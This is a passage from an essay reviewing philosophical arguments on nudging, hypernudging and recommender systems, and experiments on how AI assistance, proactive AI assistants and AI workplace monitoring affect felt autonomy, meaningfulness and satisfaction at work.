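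Consent might answer the objection about another's will, but it is hard to obtain at work. The economist Robert Sugden would allow nudges that benefit both sides, and would let customers show by their purchases which ones they accept. Ruehle replies that employees cannot shop around like customers. Changing jobs is difficult, applicants know little about an employer's software, and few people choose a job based on its nudges. Rozeboom, another business ethicist, would permit managers to use nudges that an employee could reasonably expect and that the employer discloses. Ruehle considers this insufficient, because a worker may see exactly how a nudge works but have no power to stop it. She would require employers to have reasons that staff could accept and to give staff a way to challenge a nudge, for instance through a works council. This seems a sensible division of labour, because a works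 council could well want to discuss the driver's reminder but would not have time to debate minor nudges such as the printer's.

### What people want, and what they want to want

In the early 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave a more exact account of when a choice is someone's own. They distinguished first-order desires, such as an urge to check work email at dinner, from second-order desires, which are desires about those urges. A person who checks her email acts autonomously in their sense if she approves of the urge, but not if she wishes she didn't have it, because she has not made that desire her own. Kant was stricter, and held that people who follow their whims without asking whether they should are not governing themselves, even if nobody has manipulated them.

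This distinction is behind much of the criticism of recommender systems, including the worry in *Recommended Selves* about a gap between people's clicks and their considered wishes. Rewarding a system only for clicks does not train it to detect that gap. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) goes further and argues that these systems may not let people form second-order desires at all, because they rely on passive, "voyeuristic" engagement that gives people no occasion to consider what they want to want.

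Burr and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for the gap. The first is figures from the campaign Time Well Spent and the app Moment, in which Facebook users spent an average of 59 minutes a day on the service and 64% regretted their use of it. The second is a 2012 experiment that Cristianini helped run. The researchers trained a model to use titles and short descriptions to tell the most-clicked stories from others that had appeared in the same "top stories" section on the same day. They then scored 33 British and American outlets by the tastes of BBC readers, and tabloids such as the Daily Mirror scored higher than the BBC.

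Burr and colleagues suggest that these readers could not resist tabloid stories when they appeared, even though they had not looked for them. The readers may instead have valued the BBC's accuracy, which a model of headlines and clicks could not measure. In both cases, the clicks did not show why they had chosen the BBC.

A recommender can also help people act on their considered goals. *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (Danaher, 2018) argued that too many options can leave people stuck or full of regret, although experiments on this "paradox of choice" have had mixed results. By filtering the options, an assistant could bring people's choices closer to what they want to want. This argument is most convincing when they have told the assistant what that is. Burr and colleagues describe a fitness tracker that picks a personalised moment to tell its wearer, who has committed to sleeping earlier,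 that it is almost time for bed. Like the message to the driver, this reminder arrives when the person may be about to do something else, but the wearer set the goal.

Danaher (2019) draws on the legal scholar Michal Gal to make a similar distinction in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*. He regards a tool that carries out a user's stated preference as plainly good for autonomy, and a tool that predicts preferences from data as much less so. Self-restraint tools hold people to their long-term interests. Danaher wrote the chapter using one that blocked his access to more distracting programs. A simple record of his behaviour on an unblocked computer might have suggested that he preferred the distractions.

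### A reward that depends on the user

Burr and colleagues put these arguments into a common model. They describe a recommender as an agent with a set of possible actions, such as the videos it could show, and a model of its environment. The environment includes the user, and the agent's reward depends on what the user does. The agent chooses the action *a\** with the highest expected reward:

*a\** = argmaxₐ Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

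Here sᵢ is the present situation, and each sⱼ is a situation that might follow, such as the user clicking or leaving. P is the probability of sⱼ if the agent takes action *a*, and U is the reward sⱼ would bring. For each action, the agent multiplies P by U for every sⱼ and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the largest total. Real systems often estimate this total instead of calculating it in full.

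Suppose a video site earns one unit for each click and nothing otherwise, so it scores each video by the probability of a click. Sam clicks on 10% of the documentaries it shows him and 25% of the videos about celebrity quarrels, so the site shows him a quarrel. He estimates that an evening with a documentary is worth five times as much to him, but this affects the scores only if it changes what he clicks on. It often does, since people tend to click on things they value, so recommendations can be useful even when the site is designed only to maximize clicks. After each choice, the system updates its probabilities and starts again.

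The user also chooses among actions by their likely results, though only roughly and with limited time. Burr and colleagues classify influences by which part of the user's decision they affect.

| Influence | How it works on the user's decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Removes options or attaches conditions to them | An advert that the viewer cannot skip |
| Deception | Gives a false picture of what an option will bring | A headline that misdescribes the article |
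| Trading | Offers options that benefit both sides | A news site finds articles the reader values, and gains clicks |
| Nudging | Uses biases and shortcuts without misdescribing the options | A cue that other people like a video the site wants to promote |

The classification is useful because it separates different cases that the word "manipulation" covers, though some of its borders are debatable. It treats a compulsory advert as a mild form of coercion. For Danaher, coercion requires a threat to make someone worse off than they were before, and by that standard the advert is only an unattractive offer. An insurer's health app that threatened to raise premiums for users who ignored its advice would be coercive by both definitions.

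Burr and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from benefit. A good default can leave people better off while making a decision for them, and someone who ignores a helpful shortlist to browse the whole catalogue may exercise more autonomy but get a worse result. So users may like a recommendation that didn't respect their autonomy.

The model so far leaves out that users learn too. If Sam watches more extreme political videos, he may come to think that most people hold such views, click on more of them and so train the system to show him more. Burr and colleagues worry that such feedback loops could change beliefs or lead to addiction, but they concede that the evidence is thin. They cite an American study that found polarisation had grown more among people over 75 than among those under 40, although older people used social media less.

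As a remedy, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's group proposes building systems that remain uncertain about what people really want and therefore act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. Burr and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because people act sometimes from habit and sometimes after deliberation, and clicks do not show which of the two a system should follow.

### The hypernudge

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" in 2017 for steering that learns from each person's behaviour and keeps rearranging that person's options in response. The canteen's fruit, by contrast, stands in the same place for everyone. A ride-hailing app could find, for example, that one driver responds to earnings targets, another to badges and a third to comparisons with colleagues. It could then send each driver the message that works, and try something new when the effect wears off.

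There are several reasons to think adaptive, personalised nudges differ in kind from a fixed default. People can learn to discount a trick that stays the same, but an adaptive system changes the trick when they do. Danaher adds that people's ability to resist influence evolved to deal with other people acting at human speed. Personalisation also makes collective resistance harder, because drivers who each see different messages have no common grievance.

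Danaher disagreed in 2018, writing that hypernudging differs from ordinary nudging "by degree and not by kind". He argued that people's preferences have never been entirely their own work. The medieval Church, for example, shaped the choices of ordinary Europeans from birth to death. He also thought that adaptation tended to serve people's existing preferences rather than impose new ones. A year later he was more worried, calling hypernudging a distinctively algorithmic way of undermining autonomy and allowing that personalisation may serve people's lower-order instincts instead of the preferences they endorse. He still cautioned against exaggerating how personal these tools are, since most generalise from the data of very many users.

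Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, which requires that it be easy to avoid, suggests a way to settle whether the difference is one of kind. A system rewarded each time a person complies will tend to select the messages that person finds hardest to refuse, so the better it learns, the less its messages will meet the definition. At some point the difference in degree becomes a difference in kind, at least for anyone who defends nudges because people can decline them. How soon real systems reach that point depends on how much personal tailoring adds to their influence, which only experiments can show.

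### Two verdicts on assistants and recommenders

Danaher also assesses the claim that AI assistants cause their users' minds to degenerate. The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead argued in 1911 that civilisation advances by letting people do more things without thinking, which frees them to think about what matters. The writer Nicholas Carr replied that people who hand over mental work lose the ability to do it, and so may have less capacity for thought. Danaher accepts that a skill may fade with disuse but does not think this is always a loss. For example, his bank's software now sorts his spending, so he no longer tries to keep track of it in his head. He saves more money, and he never enjoyed the task.

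He concludes that people should avoid an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to spread to other tasks, and the assistant brings little practical benefit. They should also keep up a skill if they may have to manage without the tool. This is sound advice for household budgets, where the user can check the result against a bank balance. It is harder to apply to a medical diagnosis or a hiring decision, where a person who has lost the skill may be unable to tell that the tool is failing.

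Danaher assesses the charge that AI assistants undermine autonomy using three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Autonomous people are rational enough to plan for their goals, have an adequate range of options, and have independence from coercion and manipulation. He thinks assistants seldom threaten rationality, because someone who defers to one usually still has reasons for deferring. Assistants can improve the range of options by making it manageable, though a map that highlights a single route may in effect leave the user only one option. His main concern is independence, since companies design most assistants for profit and keep control of them after people start using them.

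By 2019 Danaher had extended this concern to micro-domination, an idea he took from Tom O'Shea's work on disability. People who depend on carers to get up, eat and go out are subject to many decisions that are each too small to contest but together govern their lives. Danaher thinks that a network of tools that choose someone's route, news and next film could have a similar effect. The comparison is a little strained, because most people can delete an app more easily than they can dismiss a carer. It fits better where people are penalised for refusing, as a driver would be if an insurer charged more to anyone who declined monitoring. He suggests that the law might ban tools that adapt too quickly for people to resist, and favour tools that follow stated preferences.

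Lav Varshney's *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* is more critical. It takes from medical ethics the view that autonomy requires liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity for intentional action). It argues that recommenders threaten liberty because they influence behaviour, and often threaten agency because people who face a take-it-or-leave-it choice do not give informed consent. Medical ethics also imposes a duty to disclose what people need to know to decide for themselves. A doctor who uses an AI's treatment advice without telling the patient fails in this duty.

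Every ranking influences people, but that isn't enough to support the argument about liberty. If every influence counted as control, a librarian's display table would violate autonomy too. Varshney's proposal to measure respect for autonomy with psychologists' tests is more practical. His example is the Index of Autonomous Functioning, on which people rate how well their actions fit their values, how interested they are in their own experience, and how little others control them. Designers could average the scores over many users and train systems to raise them, though he did not test the idea. Since such a scale measures felt autonomy, a system trained on it might learn to make people feel freer without giving them more freedom.

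### Missing warnings and slow changes of value

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) focus on the person who makes a decision with a machine's help, rather than the people it affects. They examine autonomy within one field of skill, because a radiologist could lose it in reading scans and keep it everywhere else. Their account uses both parts of autonomy, competence and authenticity.

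A user's competence suffers immediately if a tool gives no sign that it is failing. A cracked shovel looks and feels wrong. A radiologist who sees a patient breathe during an MRI scan knows the image will be poor and pauses the machine. But a wrong answer from an AI system usually looks just like a right one, and its confidence score may not help, because a tiny change to a picture can make a classifier confidently mistaken. The user then has to rely on a general claim about accuracy, which she can't use to check the particular answer in front of her.

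Buijsman and colleagues regard this as a loss of autonomy as well as accuracy. Skilled people rely on feelings of doubt or ease to judge when to slow down and think. If a tool feels equally easy to use whether it is right or wrong, its user can no longer tell when her decisions serve her own goals. She may accept too much of its advice or, if she distrusts it, too little. Over the years she may also lose the skill needed to catch its errors.

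For example, NarxCare, software that estimates whether a patient is addicted to opioids, includes prescription painkillers bought for the patient's pet in its calculation. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving doctors information that would cast doubt on such a score, for instance by flagging prescriptions from vets, and warning users when a case differs from the system's training data. But doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. Better warnings would give them a reason to disagree with the score but wouldn't reduce that risk.

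The threat to authenticity is slower. Frankfurt's test is whether a person's desires fit together at the moment of choice, so someone whose values a machine has gradually changed can pass it. Buijsman and colleagues therefore look at how the values came about. They propose that, at a minimum, people must be able to become aware of a change in their values, because otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits who they are.

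Two experiments suggest that AI can cause changes that fail this condition. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased assistant kept making more errors after it was removed. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people wrote about social media with a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned the same way. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted it. Both experiments measured effects soon after use, so the gradual build-up over years is a prediction. The condition also concerns whether people could have noticed a bias, and failing to notice it doesn't show that they couldn't. Still, such changes would be hard to repair, because switching off the tool doesn't restore people's old values, and they may no longer want them back.

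Some losses of autonomy do no harm. Calculators have weakened people's mental arithmetic, but they are very reliable, their serious errors are easy to spot, and people who learned arithmetic first keep a general feel for numbers. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost little if she produces better programs with an AI assistant. In these cases people have less control over how the work is done but more control over what it achieves. Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions or govern their own values. They also make an exception for learners, since a student who never learns to code may be unable to judge what the assistant produces.

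They recommend giving people and machines separate jobs where possible, so that the person does more than correct a machine. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and a suspicious finding by either led to further tests. This found more cancers, and the radiologist kept using her skills as before. To protect authenticity, they suggest interruptions that prompt people to reflect, and systems that adapt to each user's values. The second suggestion is in tension with Yeung's warning, because a system with enough information about someone's values to adapt to them also has much of the information needed to steer that person.

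### Agreement, and the badge

These writers largely agree that a defensible nudge or recommendation must not deceive or threaten, and must serve a goal that the person holds on reflection. The person must also be able to find out that it is being used and refuse it without much effort or loss. These requirements become stricter as the stakes rise. None of the writers calls for eliminating all influence, and even Varshney wants to improve recommenders rather than abolish them.

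Writers disagree over whether a person's own approval can settle whether a nudge undermines their autonomy. Thaler and Sunstein make people the judges of their own welfare. In his 2018 paper, Danaher says that people's judgement of whether a choice has made them happy is authoritative and that no third party can second-guess it. Ruehle describes a case that challenges this view. A ride-hailing app offers badges to drivers who accept rides in dangerous neighbourhoods. At first a driver doesn't care about the badges, because he drives to earn a living. After some months he enjoys the recognition and sincerely wants to be the kind of driver who collects them.

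He considers himself content, and his first-order and second-order desires agree. Ruehle calls this indoctrination, because the company produced both desires for its own ends. For Buijsman and colleagues, much depends on whether he could notice the change and reconcile it with his deeper commitments. But if he looks back and approves, his approval rests partly on values he got from the app. His answer would be more convincing if the company turned off the badges for a few months and then asked him again.

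## Experiments on AI support, felt autonomy and satisfaction at work

An AI system that removes bad options should help people make good decisions, but people left with only one option may question the purpose of their role. Faas, Bergs and colleagues measured both effects in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an online experiment about overseeing delivery drones. Participants worked under time pressure, and the result was unambiguous because each drone either crashed or survived.

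### Ten drone emergencies

Participants watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated drone flying by itself, alongside readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. Near the end of each video, a sound signaled an emergency, such as a broken propeller or an obstacle ahead. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared on the screen, and participants had seven seconds to choose whether the drone should fly higher, lower, left or right, land at once, or land at a particular spot. They then explained their choice in writing and learned whether it had saved the drone.

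Faas and colleagues divided 274 people into four groups. One group could select any of the six actions. For the others, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it did not recommend, leaving four, two or one, depending on the group. In each of the first nine emergencies, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it selectable. Any other selectable actions were the wrong ones that people in an earlier study had chosen most often. In the tenth emergency, no action could save the drone, so the researchers excluded that round from the accuracy scores.

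The people with one action saved the most drones and decided fastest. They also felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the task less meaningful than the groups with two or six actions did. (Their difference in meaningfulness from the group with four was not statistically significant.)

The accuracy result follows almost entirely from the design. Someone with one button can fail only by not pressing it in time, so we can learn little from her success about working with AI systems that make mistakes. If such a system greyed out the right action, its user could not save the drone.

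The loss of autonomy and meaning is more informative, partly because it grew. After the first emergency, people with six actions rated their autonomy 0.45 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with one, a difference that could have been due to chance. After the tenth, the gap was 0.94 points. The gap in meaningfulness grew from 0.31 to 0.85, mainly because the one-action group's ratings fell while the six-action group's hardly changed. The last measurement came just after every drone had crashed, when people with one action had seen the AI's only recommendation fail. But that failure cannot explain most of the gap in meaningfulness, which had already reached 0.71 after the ninth emergency.

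Task motivation did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers measured it with one statement, "I have fun performing the task", and satisfaction with another, "I feel fulfilled performing the task". People answered the two so similarly (the correlation was 0.87) that the results for satisfaction were nearly identical. These results do not rule out an effect, because by the last round the groups with four and six actions scored about 0.4 points higher on motivation than the group with one, and the experiment was too small to tell whether a difference of that size was real.

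Among the people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy went with about five percentage points more correct decisions. This correlation does not show that employers can improve decisions by making staff feel freer, because success may have produced the feeling of autonomy. Participants found out whether they had saved the drone before they filled in the questionnaire, and someone who had just crashed one would be unlikely to agree that she could prevent crashes independently. Quick learners may also have scored higher on both felt autonomy and correct decisions.

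### How much choice is enough?

Giving participants two actions to choose from raised felt autonomy and meaningfulness about as much as giving them six. The second action was always wrong and could only crash the drone, but participants still had to decide which of the two to trust instead of following an instruction.

Faas and colleagues think this could be useful in dangerous work, where a system could remove the worst options without making its users feel powerless. They also warn that a company could exploit it by offering "pseudo-choices", which make people feel autonomous but change nothing important. Designers cannot learn from the drone experiment how to distinguish the helpful use from the exploitative one. A second option adds only a chance of error if the AI is perfect, but it might save the drone if the AI is sometimes wrong, and people could give the same answers to a questionnaire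 about felt autonomy in both cases.

People may also want some say over when they get advice. In a 2021 experiment by De Vreede and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues discuss, participants felt less autonomous when AI support was always displayed than when they could decide each time whether to reveal it. But they performed better when it was always displayed, probably because the advice was mostly accurate and people who had to ask for it used it less.

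Explanations might seem a safer way to strengthen autonomy, because they give people more information to judge with and take nothing away. *The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 557 American business students, who read about workplace decisions, such as whom to hire, along with an AI system's recommendation. Half saw the recommendation as a brief statement, and the other half saw it with six to eight bullet points of reasons. After each case, they rated statements such as "I would have control over the final outcome".

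The students who saw the detailed reasons felt slightly less autonomous, averaging 3.73 on a five-point scale against 3.84, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). Their average was lower in all six cases analysed, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. Margondai and colleagues suggest that a long list of reasons makes the AI look like an expert who has finished the thinking, so the human merely approves the result.

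They also report that students high in openness to experience felt a little freer with the detailed version, and recommend adapting explanations to people's personalities instead of requiring the same transparency for everyone. The evidence is too weak to support that recommendation. The overall effect was a tenth of a point, the researchers compared many subgroups, and students' answers to more general questions at the end about working with AI did not differ. The students were also imagining decisions that had no consequences.

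The experiment measured only felt autonomy, and even a reliable drop in it would not settle whether an AI should explain its advice. A manager who reads eight reasons for hiring a candidate may feel pushed towards that candidate, but she can also notice that one of the reasons is false. She then feels less independent but is better able to reject the advice.

### Copying, collaborating and writing alone again

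AI writing tools can take over the work itself as well as the decision. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment that Yidan Yin and three colleagues published in *Scientific Reports*. They recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks that resembled their everyday work. One group wrote without AI, another used AI to help them work on their own ideas, and a third copied and pasted AI output. Everyone then did a second writing task without AI.

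After the first task, the people who had copied from the AI felt nearly 20% less ownership of the text than those who had written without AI. Their ratings of meaningfulness and self-efficacy (confidence that they could do the task unaided) were nearly 10% lower. The group that had collaborated with the AI scored about the same as the group without it, so the lower ratings were linked to copying rather than to AI use in general.

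People who copied the AI's text also enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%, than people who wrote without AI. When they had to write the second text themselves, both ratings dropped sharply, and their satisfaction ended up 21% below that of people who had worked without AI throughout. Their self-efficacy and sense of meaning also stayed low. Collaborating with the AI on the first task protected people from the drop in satisfaction.

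Yin attributes the early enjoyment to how little effort copying takes. She thinks the experience then makes people reluctant to do the work by hand and leaves them feeling that AI could replace them. Part of the later drop could be contrast, because someone who has just submitted a polished text may judge their own next draft more harshly. The explanation matters to employers because contrast might wear off after a few days of ordinary writing, while lost confidence could lead people to rely on the tool even more. Tkacik writes that returning to unaided work does not easily undo the losses. But the whole session lasted 20 to 30 minutes, so the experiment supports this only for the one task that followed.

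The instructions also make the copying group an extreme case. *Borrowed or kept*, a reasoning experiment with similar groups, calls telling people to adopt AI output directly a boundary condition and "not a model of typical AI use", and the same applies here. Most office writing probably falls between what the two groups did, as when the claims handler changed one line of the reply to her angry customer. It would be useful to know how many changes a person has to make before the text feels like hers.

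Other experiments also found losses of meaning, though they gave less detail about how people worked. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted with manual work among 408 participants. AI use reduced both meaning and ownership, but less so for people who were already satisfied with their jobs. If this result holds up, writing tools will reduce meaning and ownership most where morale is already low.

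People may find their work less meaningful even when they don't use AI themselves. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which participants judged the same advertising slogans, but those who saw an AI label on them found the task slightly less meaningful and put in considerably less effort. A copywriter who now checks a machine's slogans may likewise care less about improving them because of their source.

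*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* argues that dissatisfaction may come partly from the experience of working with AI, in which case a firm could reduce it by changing how people use the tool while still keeping it. For example, the firm could ask staff to write their own outline first. This would use up some of the time the firm bought the tool to save, and Yin points out that pressure to be productive may push employees towards copying.

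### An assistant that speaks first

An AI system can also change a job by taking the initiative. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, filmed four versions of a team meeting with an AI assistant called TAI on the table in front of the team lead. TAI was a loudspeaker in a flowerpot, and the researchers played its lines from a computer. In two videos it spoke only when addressed by name, and in the other two it kept offering opinions. Its advice was good in one video of each pair and poor in the other. When the team discussed holidays, for example, the competent and forward TAI proposed unasked that everyone mark their dates in a digital calendar, where overlaps would show. The incompetent and reticent TAI waited for a question, then suggested that everyone email the lead.

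Fifty people watched all four videos. Half supervised others in their own jobs and answered as if they were the team lead. The other half reported to a supervisor and judged the lead as if they were on his team. One measure was a score from 1 to 125 based on Hackman and Oldham's job characteristics model, which averages the variety, completeness and significance of the work and multiplies the result by autonomy and feedback.

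| What TAI did | Average score, answering as the lead | Average score, answering as the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gave poor advice when asked | 46.0 | 48.3 |
| Gave poor advice unasked | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| Gave good advice when asked | 50.2 | 40.8 |
| Gave good advice unasked | 21.5 | 18.1 |

The lead's job lost more than half its motivating potential when a competent TAI took the initiative. Among people answering as the lead, autonomy ratings fell from 3.7 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. The TAI's initiative likewise lowered direct ratings of meaningfulness and satisfaction only when its advice was good.

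Ghosh and colleagues conclude that low competence or low proactivity generally improved how people saw the work. This is true of the averages, but a designer could wrongly infer that worse advice makes for better jobs. The averages for the competent TAI are low mostly because of the last row. Among people answering as the lead, the assistant that gave good advice and waited to be asked got the best score.

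Viewers' comments help explain the pattern. When TAI was forward and wrong, viewers saw a lead who corrected it and stayed in charge. When it was forward and right, they described the lead as "TAI's assistant", and those answering as the lead rated TAI as a superior at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 2.3 or less in the other videos. An earlier study by Sadeghian and colleagues (2024) similarly found that AI made work more meaningful as a teammate and less meaningful as a superior. An AI system's formal position may matter less than its behaviour, since TAI had no authority over anybody in the room.

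Leads and their colleagues sometimes reacted differently. Good advice made people answering as the lead feel more positive about the situation, but made those answering as the team feel less positive. One person answering as the team said the lead seemed to have few ideas of his own and so had to consult TAI. A worker could feel well supported by an AI assistant while losing standing with the people around her, and a survey of only the assistant's users would miss this.

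The forward TAI also interrupted people, and several viewers complained that it left the lead no room to speak. A competent assistant that put its suggestions in a side window might do much less harm. But interruption can't be the whole explanation, because the incompetent TAI also interrupted, yet the lead's job kept most of its meaning. With only 25 people for each point of view, the experiment is better evidence for the large fall in the last row than for the smaller differences between the lead and his team. Because everyone saw all four versions, viewers may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to compare.

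### Does a human supervisor soften AI monitoring?

Employers use AI to monitor workers as well as to help them, and many regulators and companies hope that involving a human in the process will make this monitoring more acceptable. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) used a vignette experiment to test this, asking 2,172 people from a nationally representative panel of Dutch adults to respond to a written scenario.

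Respondents read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker in a large factory that follows the safety rules and has a friendly atmosphere. They estimated how satisfied the worker was with the job, how meaningful and socially useful the worker found it, and what a fair wage would be. In the story, the factory then introduced a new safety system that continuously checked for faulty machines, missing protective gear and signs of fatigue, and made recommendations such as taking a break. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that human supervisors, an AI system, or both together did this. All respondents then answered the same questions again.

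| Difference from human supervisors, in standard deviations | AI only | AI and human together |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Social value | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |

The first three differences are small. The respondents' initial satisfaction ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1 on a seven-point scale, so 0.15 standard deviations is roughly a sixth of a point. These differences are also between new systems, so they do not show that the worker's estimated satisfaction fell below its level before the factory changed anything.

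Nikolova had expected respondents to rate the mixed system between the other two, because a supervisor would still offer personal contact, which earlier research links closely to meaningful work, and workers would still answer to a human being. But respondents rated it almost the same as the AI alone. The last two rows of the table suggest a reason, as people thought both AI systems much less respectful of dignity and privacy than human supervisors, even though they expected all three systems to be about equally effective. If people object to a machine watching workers' faces and movements all day, adding a human supervisor does not remove that objection.

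This explanation is plausible, but Nikolova proposed it after seeing the results, and the experiment did not test whether privacy concerns caused the lower satisfaction. The vignettes also varied only who did the monitoring and gave the advice. The results might have been different if a supervisor could switch the system off or a worker could refuse a recommended break. The experiment is therefore evidence that human presence alone is not enough, as the theory of meaningful human control would also imply, but it does not show whether human authority would help.

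Respondents did not think that workers should be paid more for being monitored by AI. Economists usually expect employers to have to pay more to attract people to a less satisfying job, and Nikolova finds the result hard to explain. Perhaps people see wages as a reward for output, which the safety system does not change.

The vignette measures expectations well, but it cannot show how a monitored worker feels. Respondents were guessing about a fictional stranger. Their average age was about 55, and fewer than half were working. Nikolova found much the same results after excluding people over 66, and also after excluding those who had failed comprehension checks or answered unusually fast, so retirement and carelessness don't explain the results. But someone who has worn a smart helmet for a year may have stopped noticing it, or may have learned that her employer uses its data in disputes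 about sick leave. Respondents who had only read a paragraph couldn't draw on either experience. Measuring expectations still has some practical value, because applicants and staff form opinions about such systems before using them.

### Which outcomes move together

| Experiment | What fell | What did not fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone emergencies: one action instead of several | Felt autonomy, meaningfulness | Accuracy rose; motivation and satisfaction showed no clear change |
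| Office writing: copying instead of writing by hand | Ownership, self-efficacy, meaningfulness | Enjoyment and satisfaction with the result rose at first |
| Team meeting: a competent AI that takes the initiative | Autonomy, meaningfulness, satisfaction | No main rating of the job held up |
| Factory safety: AI monitoring instead of human supervisors | Satisfaction, meaningfulness, social value | Expected effectiveness and fair pay stayed about the same |

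Meaningfulness fell in all four experiments, and felt autonomy or ownership fell wherever the researchers measured it. The effect on satisfaction was much less consistent. An employer who introduced a writing tool and surveyed only satisfaction the same day might record an improvement and miss that people felt less ownership of their work.

Satisfaction and meaningfulness both fell when people judged an imagined job, but diverged when people did the task themselves. This may be because people reading a vignette know little about the job and form a general impression that influences all their answers. Nikolova's data give some support to this explanation. Her respondents' ratings of meaningfulness and social value had a correlation of 0.82, although a safety system does not change what the factory makes or who needs it. By contrast, a person who has just pasted in an AI's text has separate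 reasons to like the result and to feel that she contributed nothing. But the experiments also differ in what the AI did, so the method may not explain the difference in results.

AI involvement does not always lower these ratings. They barely fell in Yin's collaborating group, and Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people gained self-efficacy and satisfaction when an AI system delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. Ratings fell mostly when the AI left people little to contribute or observed them. This is roughly what self-determination theory would predict, since it emphasizes choice and competence.

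### From half an hour to a working life

None of the four main experiments measured how AI affected participants' satisfaction with their own jobs. Faas and colleagues asked whether a drone task was fulfilling, Yin's team asked whether people liked the text they had produced, and participants in the other two answered questions about a job shown in a video or described in a paragraph.

The widening gaps in the drone experiment suggest that a longer study would find larger effects. Research on work design supports this, since meaningful work tends to predict later motivation and satisfaction. But the gaps may have widened partly because people with one action learned, between the first emergency and the fifth, that they would never get a second. Once they knew this, their ratings could have levelled off soon afterwards. They had worked with the system for only about ten minutes in total.

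In a real job, workers can also adapt in ways that the experiments' instructions ruled out. Participants in Yin's copying group could not decide halfway through to write the opening paragraph themselves, and those with one drone action could not complain to a manager about the software. Some workers would do these things, while others would look for different work, which would make the remaining staff appear more satisfied than the original group had been.

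Yin's professionals did tasks from their own fields, so their answers are more relevant to office work than those of Faas and colleagues' participants, who had probably never overseen a drone. Faas and colleagues suggest that restricting choices might bother trained pilots more than professional overseers, who expect to intervene only occasionally. Every video in their experiment also ended in an emergency, whereas a real overseer might wait all day for one. Boredom could then affect her sense of meaning more than the number of buttons does.

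For a rough comparison with people in actual jobs, Nikolova cites a study of German workers by Giuntella and colleagues (2025), in which working with AI lowered job satisfaction by about 0.05 standard deviations, a third of her own estimate for AI-only monitoring. The German figure covers many uses of AI between 2000 and 2020, mostly before chatbots could draft a report, and few of those workers would have had an AI system monitoring them for signs of fatigue.

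## Experiments on when people delegate and whether they catch errors

In the drone and writing experiments, researchers decided how much of the task the AI took over. Outside the laboratory, people often decide how much to delegate, and their decision depends partly on how much they value choosing for themselves. Economists measure that value as the extra expected payoff a person needs before giving up a choice.

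### What a choice is worth

The value of choosing itself is hard to isolate because most choices also have a practical benefit. Someone who pays extra to pick a train seat may just want to sit by the window. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, removed this benefit by first finding two options that a person liked equally.

Their 1,422 online participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. In every round, lottery A had a 25% chance of paying 600 points and a 75% chance of paying 1,600. Lottery B was equally likely to pay 600 points or a larger prize. A program changed the larger prize from round to round to find the amount at which the participant liked both lotteries equally. Participants then decided ten times whether to pick one of these two lotteries themselves, at a price, or let a stranger pick for free. Some prices were negative, so participants received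 a bonus for making the choice themselves.

Suppose Nora likes the lotteries equally when B's larger prize is 2,300 points. Lottery A's expected payoff is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 1,600 = 1,350 points, and B's is 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 2,300 = 1,450. She wants the extra 100 points because B is riskier. She doesn't mind which lottery the stranger picks, so if she cared only about the payoff, she would not pay even 10 points to choose. But she pays when the price is 180 points and delegates when it is 200.

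Suppose either lottery is worth U to her, making the choice herself is worth an extra d, and the price of choosing is p. Choosing is then worth U + d − p and delegating is worth U, so she is indifferent when p = d. Her d is therefore about 190 points, or 14% of lottery A's expected payoff. She would give up the choice only if delegating left her at least that much better off.

Nora is typical of the 53.8% of participants who were willing to pay to choose, who gave up 14% of the expected payoff on average. Another 19.1% put no value on choosing. The remaining 27.1% would give up an average of 9% to have the stranger choose. Across all participants, being able to choose was worth an average of 5% of the expected payoff. Errors in finding the point of indifference do not explain this average, because it was about the same (5.6%) among the half of participants whose choices were most consistent.

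In another version, participants could delegate to a coin toss instead of a person. The average value they placed on choosing fell by half, although 46.7% still paid to choose. People may therefore pay partly to stop someone else from deciding for them. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a preference for choosing from a dislike of leaving the outcome to chance. The stakes were also tiny, with ten points worth less than a penny and Nora's 190 points worth less than 19 pence. People may value a choice of job or doctor quite differently.

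The measure was unrelated to people's answers on standard questionnaires about autonomy, control and self-efficacy. Asking employees how free they feel may therefore be a poor way to learn how much they would sacrifice to keep making a decision themselves.

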